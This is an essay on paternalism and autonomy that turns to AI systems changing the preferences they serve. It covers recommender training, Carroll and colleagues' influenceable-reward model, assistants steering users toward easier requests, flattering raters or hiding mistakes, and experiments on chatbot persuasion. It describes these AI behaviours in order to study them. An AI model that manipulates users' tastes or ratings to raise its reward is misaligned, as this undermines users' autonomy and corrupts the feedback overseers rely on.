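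The British economist Robert Sugden has long objected to policies based on what people would want if they thought more carefully. In "Taking Unconsidered Preferences Seriously" (2006), he argued that people have an interest in being able to get whatever they turn out to want, even if those wants are changeable and poorly thought out. On this view, a government that tries to work out which of a person's preferences are good enough to count is making a judgment that belongs to that person.

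Sugden has made a related criticism of nudges. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler use this term for changes to how a choice is presented that predictably alter what people do, without forbidding any option or making it much more expensive. They say nudges should make people better off in those people's own judgment. Sugden replies that this gives no guidance when someone's judgment depends on how the choice was presented. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, reproduces an example from Sunstein's reply to Sugden. An employer automatically enrols Mary in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she has no wish to switch. If it had put her in the expensive plan, she might have been equally happy to stay. If she would have approved of either plan, the employer can't use her approval to choose between them.

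Qizilbash (2009), in *Well-Being, Preference Formation and the Danger of Paternalism*, sees a danger in defining well-being by highly idealised preferences. Officials can't find out what these preferences are, but can appeal to them to justify interfering in a wide range of cases. He notes that Sunstein, like Amartya Sen, relies on democratic debate to correct preferences that have adapted to bad conditions. Debate exposes people to reasons they hadn't considered, but the people debating grew up under the same laws as everyone else.

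Sunstein responds to the charge of paternalism by arguing that no neutral policy is available. The law has to assign ownership of the river, and Mary's employer has to either enroll her in a plan or leave her out. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a government could leave preferences as it found them, but it doesn't show that a government may set out to change them. The fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't justify adding more on purpose.

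His case is strongest where the remedy gives people more options. If the government lifts the ban on women's work and offers Ines an apprenticeship, she can still keep house, so even Sugden has no reason to object. A policy that people dislike is also not always paternalistic. If Ines would rather keep the ban and the government lifts it for the sake of other women, it is not overriding her preference for her own good. The objection is stronger if the government closes off the life she now prefers and tells her that she only thinks she likes it.

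### Does the state owe equal respect to every preference?

Valdman (2007), in *Respecting Persons, Respecting Preferences*, argues that what the state owes its citizens depends partly on how their preferences were formed. In his view, the state has a prima facie duty (one that other considerations can outweigh) to help people satisfy their autonomous preferences, because this is part of respecting them as persons, but it has no such duty towards preferences that are not autonomous.

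Valdman compares two people. Mary (not the woman with the health plan) wants to be a painter, and her wish developed in an unobjectionable way and suits her character. Jim prefers detective stories to biographies, but his preference developed in the wrong way, does not fit the rest of his character, and has no strong reasons behind it. If the state could help only one of them, it seems to have more reason to help Mary. Valdman chose tastes with no obvious moral importance so that readers would respond only to their origins. He also lets readers suppose that Mary and Jim want the same thing and differ only in how they came to want it.

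He does not base the duty on well-being, so he doesn't have to claim that Mary would enjoy her success more. He compares a preference to a possession, except that a person can come to own money by accident, such as by inheriting a fortune from an unknown relative, but can own a preference only by making it her own. He also rejects the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's proposal to count only people's preferences about what they themselves will enjoy, not their preferences about what others should get.

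The comparison between Mary and Jim is persuasive when applied to grants and scholarships. But Valdman is describing a duty to help, and the state may not override a preference merely because it has no duty to help satisfy it. Darwall's middle-aged daughter has the authority to refuse broccoli, wherever her dislike of it came from. Jim, too, would have a complaint if an official took away his detective stories.

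Even as a rule for giving help, Valdman's view could be hard on people whom injustice has already harmed. If Ines's love of housework is not autonomous, the state would owe her no help with the only life she now wants, even though the state turned her against the other one. It would be better for the state to help her consider the alternatives and then support whichever life she chooses. Valdman could agree, since respecting Ines as a person surely includes giving her the chance to have preferences of her own.

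### How Arneson changed his mind about paternalism

Arneson came to accept much more interference than Valdman's argument supports, for reasons that have little to do with where preferences come from. In 1980, he was still defending Mill's absolute ban. Others wanted an exception for choices that are not fully voluntary. Arneson objected that they tended to confuse voluntary choices with rational ones, so the exception would let the state interfere whenever someone acted against her own interests.

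"Paternalism, Utility, and Fairness" (1989) asks who loses under such a ban. Some people are good at making choices because of their genes and upbringing, and others are bad at it through no fault of their own. Suppose a law against very expensive loans costs Greta 50 euros a year, because she reads every contract and occasionally found one of these loans useful. It saves Otto the same amount, because he never reads what he signs. The gain and the loss cancel out, but Otto was probably worse off than Greta already, partly because he has been signing bad contracts all his life. If benefits to worse-off people matter more, the law is an improvement.

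Arneson repeated this argument in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005), calling strict antipaternalism "an ideology of the good choosers". His main target was Feinberg, who accepted only soft paternalism. Under soft paternalism, the criminal law may stop a man from harming himself if his choice is not voluntary enough, as when he is about to sprinkle poison on his food, thinking it is salt. Hard paternalism would also let the law stop him when he knows what he is doing. Feinberg ruled this out absolutely, because he thought each person has a right to govern her own life much as a nation governs its territory.

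Arneson thinks that comparing people to sovereign nations works against Feinberg. A nation's right to govern itself includes the right to base its policies on delusions, and nobody proposes that its neighbours invade to correct them. If people were sovereign in the same way, even soft paternalism would be wrong. If soft paternalism is acceptable because we care what happens to people who choose badly, it is odd to stop caring once a disastrous choice is voluntary enough. Careful deliberation doesn't guarantee a good life, and a lucky person can live very well without it.

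He also denies that any right is absolute. Stealing a spare shirt button infringes someone's property rights, but it matters very little. A seat belt law and a theocracy that dictates how to live both infringe a right against paternalism, but the seat belt law barely does so. When the infringement is slight and the benefit to the person is enormous, he thinks insisting on the right is fanatical. For example, the state could require hikers to wear red in the hunting season, even if they all understood the danger and went without red for the thrill.

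Feinberg's view also favours a person's present self over their future self when the two conflict. Young people may choose to smoke because it looks stylish, although they know that older smokers usually regret having started. If the choice is voluntary enough, Feinberg holds that the state may not forbid it to protect their future selves. Arneson sees the present self as closer to a trustee, who has a duty not to waste her life. He leaves the duty vague and accepts that many kinds of life can meet it, so he thinks coercion might be justified only when someone fails very badly.

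In a note to the 2005 essay, Arneson says he defended something close to an absolute ban on paternalism in 1980, "not very consistently or successfully". The order of his writings suggests that concerns about fairness changed his mind first. In 1989 he still thought of welfare as the satisfaction of informed preferences, and the argument about bad choosers doesn't require a more objective view, since Otto's loans are bad for him by his own standards. Giving up the preference view of welfare then removed another obstacle to accepting paternalism. If a person's good is just getting whatever she wants, even counting blades of grass, it may not matter very much if she voluntarily gives it up. Much more is at stake if she could have had friendship and achievement instead.

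Arneson returned to the subject in "Nudge and Shove" (2015). According to its abstract, which appears in *Ethics of Behavioural Science Policy* (2016), he suggests that interfering with someone's choices to help her is paternalistic only if it is against her will. So a reminder that she welcomes would not be paternalistic, while a nudge that she resents could be, even if it left all her options open. He also assumes that people have a personal prerogative, up to a point, to do less well than they could. Past that point, what a person wills can remove the presumption against interfering with her. Wanting large dinners may fall within this prerogative, while wanting to drive drunk on an empty road may not. This test depends on what a person wants and how bad it is for her, so it would give the same answer whether or not someone had manipulated her.

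### A campaign against gambling

Suppose a city wants people to spend less on slot machines. Viktor, an adult, loses about a third of his wages on them. The city can give him reasons to stop, change his options, or change what he wants without his reflecting on it.

A government could give Viktor reasons by putting a notice on each machine that explains what an hour of play costs. If he bets one euro a spin, plays 600 spins an hour, and gets back 90 cents of each euro on average, he loses about 60 euros an hour. *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism* points out that Mill had little to say about such warnings, because they involve no coercion. The notice leaves Viktor to decide whether the fun is worth the money. It will probably help Greta more than Otto, which is Arneson's worry about relying on people's own choices.

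Changing the options can mean anything from a nudge to a ban. The city could give each player a loss limit of 20 euros a day, which he can raise by filling in a form. It could tax the machines, which even Feinberg would allow, since he objected only to paternalism in the criminal law. Or it could ban them. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, prefers nudges because people who reject one may have good reasons, but says that nudgers might support bans if the evidence is very strong. Lichtenberg, in *For Your Own Good*, treats informing, nudging and coercing separately. The distinction matters a great deal to Viktor, who would need only to fill in a form to raise his loss limit but could be fined for playing under a ban.

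The city could bypass Viktor's reflection by paying television producers to play the machines' jingle very faintly whenever a scene shows rotting food. After a few months, the jingle would make him slightly sick. He would stop playing and believe he had grown tired of it.

Suppose each method works and Viktor loses interest in the machines. The accounts of autonomy differ on when this new preference would be his own.

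| Account | After the notice | After a ban | After the hidden jingle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | If he endorses it | If he endorses it | If he endorses it |
| Christman's 1991 conditions | Yes, if he reflected freely | Only if he would not have resisted the change in his tastes | Only if he would not have resisted the conditioning |
| Mele | Yes | Yes, unless the change bypassed his judgment and he can't reverse it | Yes, if he can shed the distaste or already had values that support it |
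| Colburn | Yes | Only if it could survive his knowing that the ban caused it | No, if it works only while hidden |
| Enoch | Yes | Yes, unless the ban was unjust to him | Probably not, since the city wronged him by deceiving him |
| Arneson's 1994 requirements | Yes, if he decides on reflection and stays ready to reconsider | Only if he also thinks it through for himself | No, unless he later thinks it through for himself |

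The notice does well on every account, though it is the method most likely to fail. The ban is harder to judge because it restricts what Viktor can do without necessarily changing what he wants. If he still longs to play, he has lost some freedom, but his longing is as much his own as before. If he gradually comes to find gambling dull because it is unavailable, his preference has adapted to his options, as Ines's did. The city should then be careful about citing his contentment in favour of the ban because, like Mary's employer, it might have had his approval either way.

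If Viktor hates his habit, the jingle might leave him more autonomous on Frankfurt's account, because it removes a desire he never sided with. Mele would probably also count the new distaste as Viktor's own, since a man who wants to quit has values that support it. But even if the preference is Viktor's own, it doesn't follow that the city had permission to produce it, any more than the dean had permission to brainwash Beth.

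On Garnett's account, the city's jingle itself reduces Viktor's autonomy, because it makes it easy for officials to subject him to their will. The design of the machines also reduces his autonomy in this way if the makers chose the lights and near misses to keep him playing without thinking. If the city instead slows the machines down or bans near misses, it removes one outside influence without adding another of the same kind, and Viktor can still gamble if he wants to.

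In his later view, Arneson does not absolutely rule out hidden methods, because he thinks sufficiently bad consequences can outweigh any right. If the jingle saved Viktor's marriage and did no harm, Arneson would have to take it seriously. He could still object that being steered by others makes a life worse, and that officials who learn to steer people in secret will not limit the practice to slot machines. Viktor could not complain about the jingle, vote against it or ask whether it worked, because he would not know it existed.

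The objection largely disappears if the gambler asks for the treatment. Many places let gamblers add themselves to a list that bars them from casinos, and the city could similarly offer the jingle as a recording for people who want to break the habit. Christman and Colburn would both accept this, since they allow people to arrange hidden influences on themselves. But a voluntary offer would not reach people like Otto, who never get round to signing up. For them, the city would still have to choose between leaving them to their losses and restricting the machines.

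## How should an AI system be judged if it can change the preferences it serves?

An AI system can change what its users want without anyone intending it to, unlike the city with the hidden jingle, which set out to change what Viktor wanted. Suppose a company trains a video app by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that earn a high score. The score here is how satisfied users are, judging by their clicks, viewing time and ratings. The app can raise it by finding videos that a user already likes or by getting her to like videos that are easy to find, and training rewards both in the same way.

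A program can change its users' tastes without having any concept of manipulation. People's tastes respond in regular ways to what they watch, and training tends to make the program exploit any regularity that raises its score. The engineers may never notice, because their figures will correctly show that users are more satisfied. How often today's systems have such effects is an empirical question. But someone who knew exactly how an app would change its users would still have to decide whether the change counted in the app's favour.

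### Two months of videos

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Lena likes long history documentaries. For two months, an app can show her either documentaries or short clips of strangers arguing. If it shows the clips, she finds them tiresome at first, but by the second month she is eager for more.

| What the app does | Month 1 | Month 2 | Total by the tastes she has at the time | Total by her initial tastes |
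|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serves her initial tastes | 6 | 6 | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Shifts her tastes | 2 | 12 by her new tastes, 1 by her old ones | 2 + 12 = 14 | 2 + 1 = 3 |

If the company scores each month by the tastes Lena has at the time, the app does better by shifting her tastes, 14 to 12. If the company scores both months by her initial tastes, the app does better by serving them, 12 to 3. Voorhoeve applied the same two standards to Paul's move from art to banking. Nobody was trying to turn Paul into a banker, but the company's choice of standard helps determine whether Lena's tastes change at all.

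The incentive to shift her tastes grows if the app plans further ahead. If each month is scored by the tastes she has at the time, serving her initial tastes for n months scores 6n, while shifting them scores 2 + 12(n − 1). An app that plans only one month ahead won't shift her tastes, since 6 is more than 2. Over a year, shifting them scores 134, compared with 72 for serving her initial tastes.

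### A model in which the preferences move

Carroll, Foote and colleagues built a formal model of this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They started from the Markov decision process, the usual model of reinforcement learning. In that model, the system takes an action, the world moves from one state to another, and a fixed reward function scores that step. The system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

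Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change too. Their model has five parts, written (S, Θ, A, T, R_θ):

- S is the set of possible states of the world, and A is the set of actions the system can take.
- Θ is the set of "cognitive states" a person can be in. A cognitive state θ covers everything that affects how she rates things, including her beliefs and moods as well as her preferences.
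- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, taken when the world is in state s and the person in state θ, leads to s′ and θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is how she would rate that step if she were in state θ.

We can use the reward function from any cognitive state to rate any step, even one when the person is in a different state. For example, we can use Lena's old tastes to rate her second month of clips, although she no longer has those tastes by then. So the model alone doesn't determine which policy is best. Carroll and colleagues call a case "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. To recommend a policy in such a case, someone has to make an ethical choice about which rule to use for scoring whole histories. Treating the person's tastes as part of the state of the world and using one big reward function doesn't avoid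 this choice, because someone must still decide which tastes to use to rate each step.

Their main example is Bob, whom an AI system can either expose to conspiracy theories or leave alone. In his natural state, Bob rates being left alone at 10 and exposure at −100. Once exposure has made him a conspiracy theorist, he rates exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100. If each step is scored by the tastes he has at the time, exposing him three times scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and leaving him alone three times scores 30. Over two steps, leaving him alone scores 20 and exposing him scores 0.

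Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple cases like Lena's, where the person has only two possible reward functions and can't go back once the system has changed her. A system that plans far enough ahead and scores each step by her tastes at the time will have an incentive to change her if her long-run average satisfaction would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it.

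### Eight ways of keeping score

The obvious response is to choose a better rule for scoring histories. Carroll and colleagues compared eight and found something wrong with each.

| Objective | How it scores what happens | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the tastes held at that step | It rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Every step by the tastes held at the end | Objections that people had along the way no longer count |
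| Initial reward | Every step by the tastes held at the start | It can hold people to tastes they would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step by the tastes the person would probably have had without the system | It gives no credit for helping her beyond those tastes, and can still favour bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but tastes must develop as they would have without the system | It may allow little except doing nothing |
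| Myopic reward | Only the next step, by present tastes | It misses later costs |
| Privileged reward | Every step by one set of tastes that the designer considers correct | The designer has to know which set that is |
| Unambiguous improvement (ParetoUD) | Allows only policies that every set of tastes the person could have rates at least as high as doing nothing, and picks one that can't be improved on for some of those tastes without loss to others | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

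One reason to use final reward is that people often understand an experience better once it is over. It also resembles how companies train chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers. But a system can improve those ratings by flattering the raters or hiding its mistakes. Final reward would also make things worse for Lena. If she rated the first month's clips at 12 as well once her tastes had changed, shifting her tastes would score 24.

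Initial reward looks safer, because a system judged by a person's original preferences apparently gains nothing by changing them. But if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned what he wanted, it would keep him one, and would draw him back if he stopped believing the theories. A therapy chatbot might likewise encourage a client's unhealthy ways of thinking because he approved of them at his first session.

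Judging an AI system by a person's initial tastes can also favour pushing him away from those tastes. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it. Judged by his initial tastes, an AI assistant should coax him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he is.

Optimizing a system only for short-term results removes the incentive to change someone's tastes over months, but it creates incentives for harmful influence that works immediately. For example, a misleading headline gets a click today but makes the reader distrust the site tomorrow. A system that also optimized for future visits would avoid the headline.

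Several of the remaining objectives require a comparison with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. This makes sense for a chatbot that someone might never have opened, but less sense for a video app, which has to show Lena something. In Bob's case, only inaction passes the test of unambiguous improvement, because by his natural tastes any exposure is worse than none. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system can't do anything clearly good, this may be a reason to ask whether it should be built. But many good teachers would fail the same test, since some possible version of the pupil would prefer not to have been taught.

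The meaning of people's values may also shift along with their tastes. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that any fixed statement of values will fit badly with the circumstances AI systems create. For example, once millions of people write with AI, it is no longer clear what honesty requires of an author. The paper adds that retraining on new preference data won't solve this, because people will express those preferences in the old vocabulary. This seems too pessimistic, since people often invent new words and distinctions, which they can use in later answers. But if AI systems influence which distinctions people draw, those answers will partly be the systems' product, as Lena's new ratings are.

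### The same numbers with a happier ending

Suppose Lena likes folk songs and uses a music service. The service can play her folk songs for two months, and she would rate each month a 6. Or it can play her Bartók's string quartets for those two months. In the first month they sound harsh, and she rates them a 2. By the second month she has learned to follow them, and she rates them a 12. With her old tastes, she would have rated that second month a 1.

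These numbers are exactly the same as the video app's, yet most people would be pleased if Lena came to love the quartets and sorry if she came to love the quarrels. We can't approve of one change and condemn the other using a rule based only on the numbers.

Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob. They give his numbers to Diana, who is lying tired on her sofa, scrolling through bad news. She doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she is energetic, she is glad of the nudges and wants them even for times when she is tired. Many people would think the trainer should nudge her, although her case is mathematically identical to Bob's.

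The numbers leave out whatever makes the difference, which a full description would include. The ratings record how much Lena likes each month's listening or viewing, but not how she came to like it or what she thinks about having been changed. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent a preference about moving from one reward function to another.

It is sometimes acceptable for a system to change people. In a series of posts, *The Value Change Problem*, the researcher Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. A music service that kept Lena on folk songs forever would also fail her. So we need a way to tell which changes are legitimate.

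### Removing the incentive

Perhaps changing a user's preferences is acceptable as long as the system has nothing to gain from it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe how an assistant could gain from such a change. If it is rewarded for carrying out each instruction well and tries to maximise its total reward, it can do better by persuading its user to give easier instructions. If a student wants help understanding Kant, for example, the assistant might steer her towards asking for limericks instead.

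As a remedy, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose an assistant that doesn't compare histories in which it receives different instructions. If the student asks about Kant, the assistant prefers a good explanation to a bad one. But it has no preference between being asked about Kant and being asked for a limerick, so it has no reason to influence what she asks. They admit that nobody yet knows how to engineer this on a large scale.

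This is worth doing if it works, because it removes the incentive to make people easy to please. But it doesn't determine which changes are legitimate. An app with no incentive to change Lena's tastes will still change them through what it shows her. And an incentive to influence someone can be harmless or even admirable. A piano teacher who takes pride in pupils who come to love music has an incentive to change them, and is usually a better teacher because of it.

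### Asking first

A user can also ask a system to change her preferences. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that we shouldn't stop recommender systems from changing what people want, because people often consent to it. It proposes that the systems learn their users' meta-preferences, or higher-order desires. If Lena tells the music service that she wants to learn to enjoy string quartets, her low rating in the first month is no more an objection than a student's initial boredom in the library.

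This explains the difference between the two Lenas fairly well, provided one asked for the quartets and the other never asked for the clips. Lena has to consent to the particular change, and at least roughly to the method. Ticking a box that says the app may "personalise your experience" is not consent to losing interest in history. But if Lena knows that the service will mix the quartets with songs she already loves to win her over, it doesn't matter that she won't notice each step. Christman and Mele said the same about people who arrange for someone else to influence them.

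But requiring consent in advance would rule out too much, as Christman's 1991 conditions did, because people come to love many things they never asked to love.

Consent can also conflict with later consent. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order her a burger. If a doctor has meanwhile told her that the diagnosis was wrong, the assistant should order the burger. But suppose the assistant learned in training that users are more satisfied when it soothes their health worries, and it has been soothing Alice's for months. The assistant has then partly caused her new request, so the request is a much weaker reason to abandon her original plan. Her words and the strength of her wish might be the same in both cases, so we have to know what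 changed her mind.

### Endorsing the change afterwards

If asking first is too strict, we could check whether the person approves in the end. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, make this eventual approval one of five limits on how an AI system may change people. They object that a system following Carroll and colleagues' most cautious objective would mostly do nothing. Within the five limits, they want a system to improve people's well-being, which they take to include objective flourishing as well as satisfied preferences.

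Their limit on regret applies at the end of a period, when the person looks back on everything that happened. The policy fails if she would then have much preferred some readily available alternative. But she judges by the preferences she has ended up with, so this limit has the same weakness as final reward. Like Mele's brainwashed Beth, Bob the conspiracy theorist would approve of what had happened to him.

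Kanwal and Tran require more than endorsement. A system also mustn't set a person's short-term wants against her deeper values too much, or make her factual beliefs less accurate. If it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open. The requirement about beliefs would probably protect Bob, since conspiracy theories are mostly false. It would protect Lena less, since she enjoys the clips for their own sake and need not have any false beliefs about them.

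The fifth limit is on the amount of influence. Kanwal and Tran compare the preferences a person would be expected to have under the system with those she would have under some baseline, such as no system at all or, for a teaching program, a human tutor. The gap at time t is Δ(t). A policy is allowed only if the gaps add up to no more than a fixed budget B, and no single gap exceeds a maximum δ:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t

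They describe δ as a limit on how fast preferences may change, but as written it limits how far preferences may have moved from the baseline by any given time. Suppose Lena learns to love Bartók in January and would never have done so without the service. That change keeps using up the budget every month, even if the service does nothing more to her tastes. A manipulative change that wears off by March uses up less of the budget. Counting only new movement could fix this, but the limit would still treat the quartets and the quarrels alike if they changed her preferences by the same amount.

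Kanwal and Tran recognise that comparing people with how they would have been anyway is inadequate when their preferences reflect discrimination or addiction. For example, leaving Ines's preferences as they were would preserve the effects of the ban.

Another possibility is to imagine the person's verdict under ideal conditions, as Arneson did in his early account of welfare. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), which cites that account, objects that the choice of conditions is itself a meta-preference. This objection may go too far, since there are good reasons to want a judgment based on accurate information, whatever one prefers. But even with better information, we would still have to decide whether the Lena who loves clips or the Lena who loved documentaries should judge.

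### Judging the system by its role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that we should judge a general-purpose assistant by what makes a good assistant rather than by a person's preferences. We judge teachers in much the same way, by standards for teaching and not just by the ratings of pupils they have shaped. On their view, a good assistant doesn't pretend to be certain what someone wants. If a person faces a hard choice between careers, it helps her understand the options without deciding which is best. It lets her values change through exploration, reflection or even drift, but avoids manipulating them. They think the people these systems affect should agree on the standards.

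This is more promising than another scoring rule because it lets us consider how a change comes about. It doesn't yet define manipulation, but the accounts of autonomy can help. Colburn would ask whether the influence could still work if the user knew about it. The music service could tell Lena exactly how it was introducing her to Bartók, and its method would probably work just as well. The video app's method might also survive disclosure, but if learning about it would annoy her enough to switch it off, it depends on her not knowing. On Arneson's 1994 account, we would ask whether she could still reconsider. Ammann similarly emphasises whether a person can slow, stop or redirect a change while it is under way. An app that kept documentaries easy to find, and sometimes suggested one, would do better by this standard than one that had made them hard to find.

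A change can pass both tests and still be bad for someone. If Lena knows what the app is doing, could easily stop it, and lets it change her until she watches only quarrels, her new taste may be her own. On Arneson's later view, she has still lost some knowledge and gained little except easy enjoyment. That would be a reason for a friend to say something, but not necessarily for a company to overrule her.

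### Rules against manipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes someone significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate clause covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation.

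The part about informed decisions resembles Mele's concern with bypassing, and the part about subliminal techniques resembles Colburn's concern with covert influence. But the requirement of significant harm concerns welfare, not autonomy. If an AI system composed a hidden jingle that cured Viktor of gambling and harmed nobody, the ban would not apply, even though the jingle bypassed his judgment completely.

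It is important that the article covers effects as well as aims, because a system that learns by trial and error may have effects nobody intended. Even so, the ban probably wouldn't apply to Lena's video app. The clips are neither subliminal nor deceptive, she knows what she is choosing each time she taps the screen, and she would deny that the app has harmed her. The article is about distorted decisions, and hers may accurately express what she now wants.

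Anthropic's rules for its Claude models don't depend on harm. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic tells the models not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency. It adds that if a model wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. Together, these rules combine Mele's concern with Colburn's and would rule out the jingle. Another test in the constitution is whether people would, on reflection, endorse relying on the model, which is closer to Frankfurt and to Christman's later account. As we saw with Bob, this test is useful only if the model hasn't already shaped the reflection.

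OpenAI wants its models to help users make their own best decisions and to avoid "steering users with an agenda". An earlier version of its rules, whose defaults appear in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, barred models from trying to change anyone's mind. Taken literally, that rule would have stopped a model from talking someone out of lemonade by explaining what sugar does to teeth. The newer wording allows arguments but discourages steering, which fits Garnett's concern with being subject to other people's wills. But an app can shift someone's tastes because clips happened to score well in training, without having an agenda in any ordinary sense.

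OpenAI also wants its models to follow a chain of command, made up of its published rules and the instructions of the company, developers and users. *Our approach to the model spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants the models to pursue independently, because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. This treats autonomy as a right to decide, as Darwall does in the case of the grown-up daughter and the broccoli. The approach is a good safeguard against a system that would override people's instructions for their own good, but a weaker one against a system that influences which instructions they give.

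Rules about what a model may do in a single conversation can also miss a change that builds up over thousands of harmless conversations. Kanwal and Tran therefore separate the actions a system learns to take from the design of the interaction, which people choose, and argue that requirements should become stricter as a system gains influence. A company whose app is used by millions of people every day could track how its users' tastes change and compare them with the tastes of similar people who use it less. It could also show Lena a list of what she used to watch and ask whether she would like to go back to it.

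## How far do AI systems change what people want?

Lena's app is invented, but researchers have run many experiments on real chatbots, writing assistants and social media feeds. Most of them measured changes in people's opinions, which are only loosely related to changes in what people want.

### Beliefs, attitudes, behaviour and basic desires

Suppose Joan, who has never thought much about nuclear weapons, talks to a chatbot about them for ten minutes. Afterwards she may think an accidental launch is more likely than she did before, which is a change of belief. She may agree more strongly that Britain should disarm, which is a change of attitude (how far she is for or against something). She may also sign a petition, which is a change in behaviour. None of this requires a change in her basic desires. She still wants her children to be safe, and the chatbot has only informed or misled her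 about what threatens them.

Joan could give up her new attitude if she learned that the chatbot's facts were wrong. A new basic desire would be harder to correct with facts, so evidence that chatbots change attitudes isn't yet evidence that they change people in the way that worried us in Lena's case. Lena could also lose all interest in history without changing her mind about any political question, and a survey of her opinions would miss that change.

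### Arguing with a chatbot

The largest experiments on attitudes appeared in *Science* in 2025. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 people in the UK and tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. The model argued for a position the researchers had chosen, and people rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100. After a conversation of about nine minutes with the most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, people's agreement was nearly 12 points higher than a control group's.

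In these experiments, giving the models personal information added less than half a point to their persuasive effect on average, though many people had feared that AI systems would persuade by tailoring their arguments to each individual. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

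Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders. They ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, without telling them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further. Coaching didn't close the gap, and the debaters matched the AI systems only when the researchers made the systems write as slowly and briefly as a person.

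In September 2026, the researchers again asked participants from the three attitude experiments for their opinions, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who answered, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

A standard worry about such experiments is that participants guess what the researchers hope to find and oblige them. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that this makes it hard to explain an effect lasting for months. Their reply is a good defence of the 1.9 points but a weaker defence of the other eleven, some of which may have been politeness and some a real change of mind that wore off. The participants were also paid volunteers, and it is unclear how many people would otherwise spend a quarter of an hour arguing about policy with a stranger.

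Chatbots can change beliefs too. As Hackenburg and colleagues recount, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found in 2024 that talking to a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Costello and others have since found that chatbots can also talk people into conspiracy theories.

### From opinions to actions

An opinion may not affect what someone does. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with a total of 14,779 people, in which chatbots asked people to sign one of eight real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and give their name and email address. In the first experiment, those who talked about the petition were 12.8 percentage points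 more likely to sign than those who had chatted about something neutral. In the second, the difference was 19.7 points.

The researchers found no sign that the chatbots that changed more minds also collected more signatures. In the second experiment, telling the chatbot to give information about the issue changed attitudes the most and produced the fewest extra signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. So the chatbots often seem to have got people to act on wishes they already had. For example, a neighbour of Joan's who has favoured disarmament for years may sign something after a seven-minute chat without wanting anything new.

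The missing correlation between attitudes and signatures is weaker evidence than it sounds. The second experiment compared only eight strategies, so a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant. The strategies also produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

In the last of the experiments with human persuaders, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with a chatbot raised the average gift by 21 pence, and a conversation with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered the same people another bonus, and neither effect was detectable. If the chatbot had given people a lasting concern for the charity's work, we would expect it to have raised the second gift too, although a test with £1 could easily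 miss a small effect.

### Suggestions that people barely notice

A writing assistant that offers to finish people's sentences can influence them while they are busy with something else, whereas a chatbot that argues with them makes its case openly. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards.

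Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues extended this to other issues in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026). In two experiments with 2,582 people, they again found that biased suggestions shifted writers' attitudes. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, the issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, and the shift was roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. The shift occurred even when people didn't accept the suggested text, so they can't simply have been adjusting their views to match text they had accepted.

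Most participants noticed neither the bias nor its effect on them. The researchers tried warning people before the task and telling them about the bias afterwards, but Naaman told Scientific American that "nothing helped".

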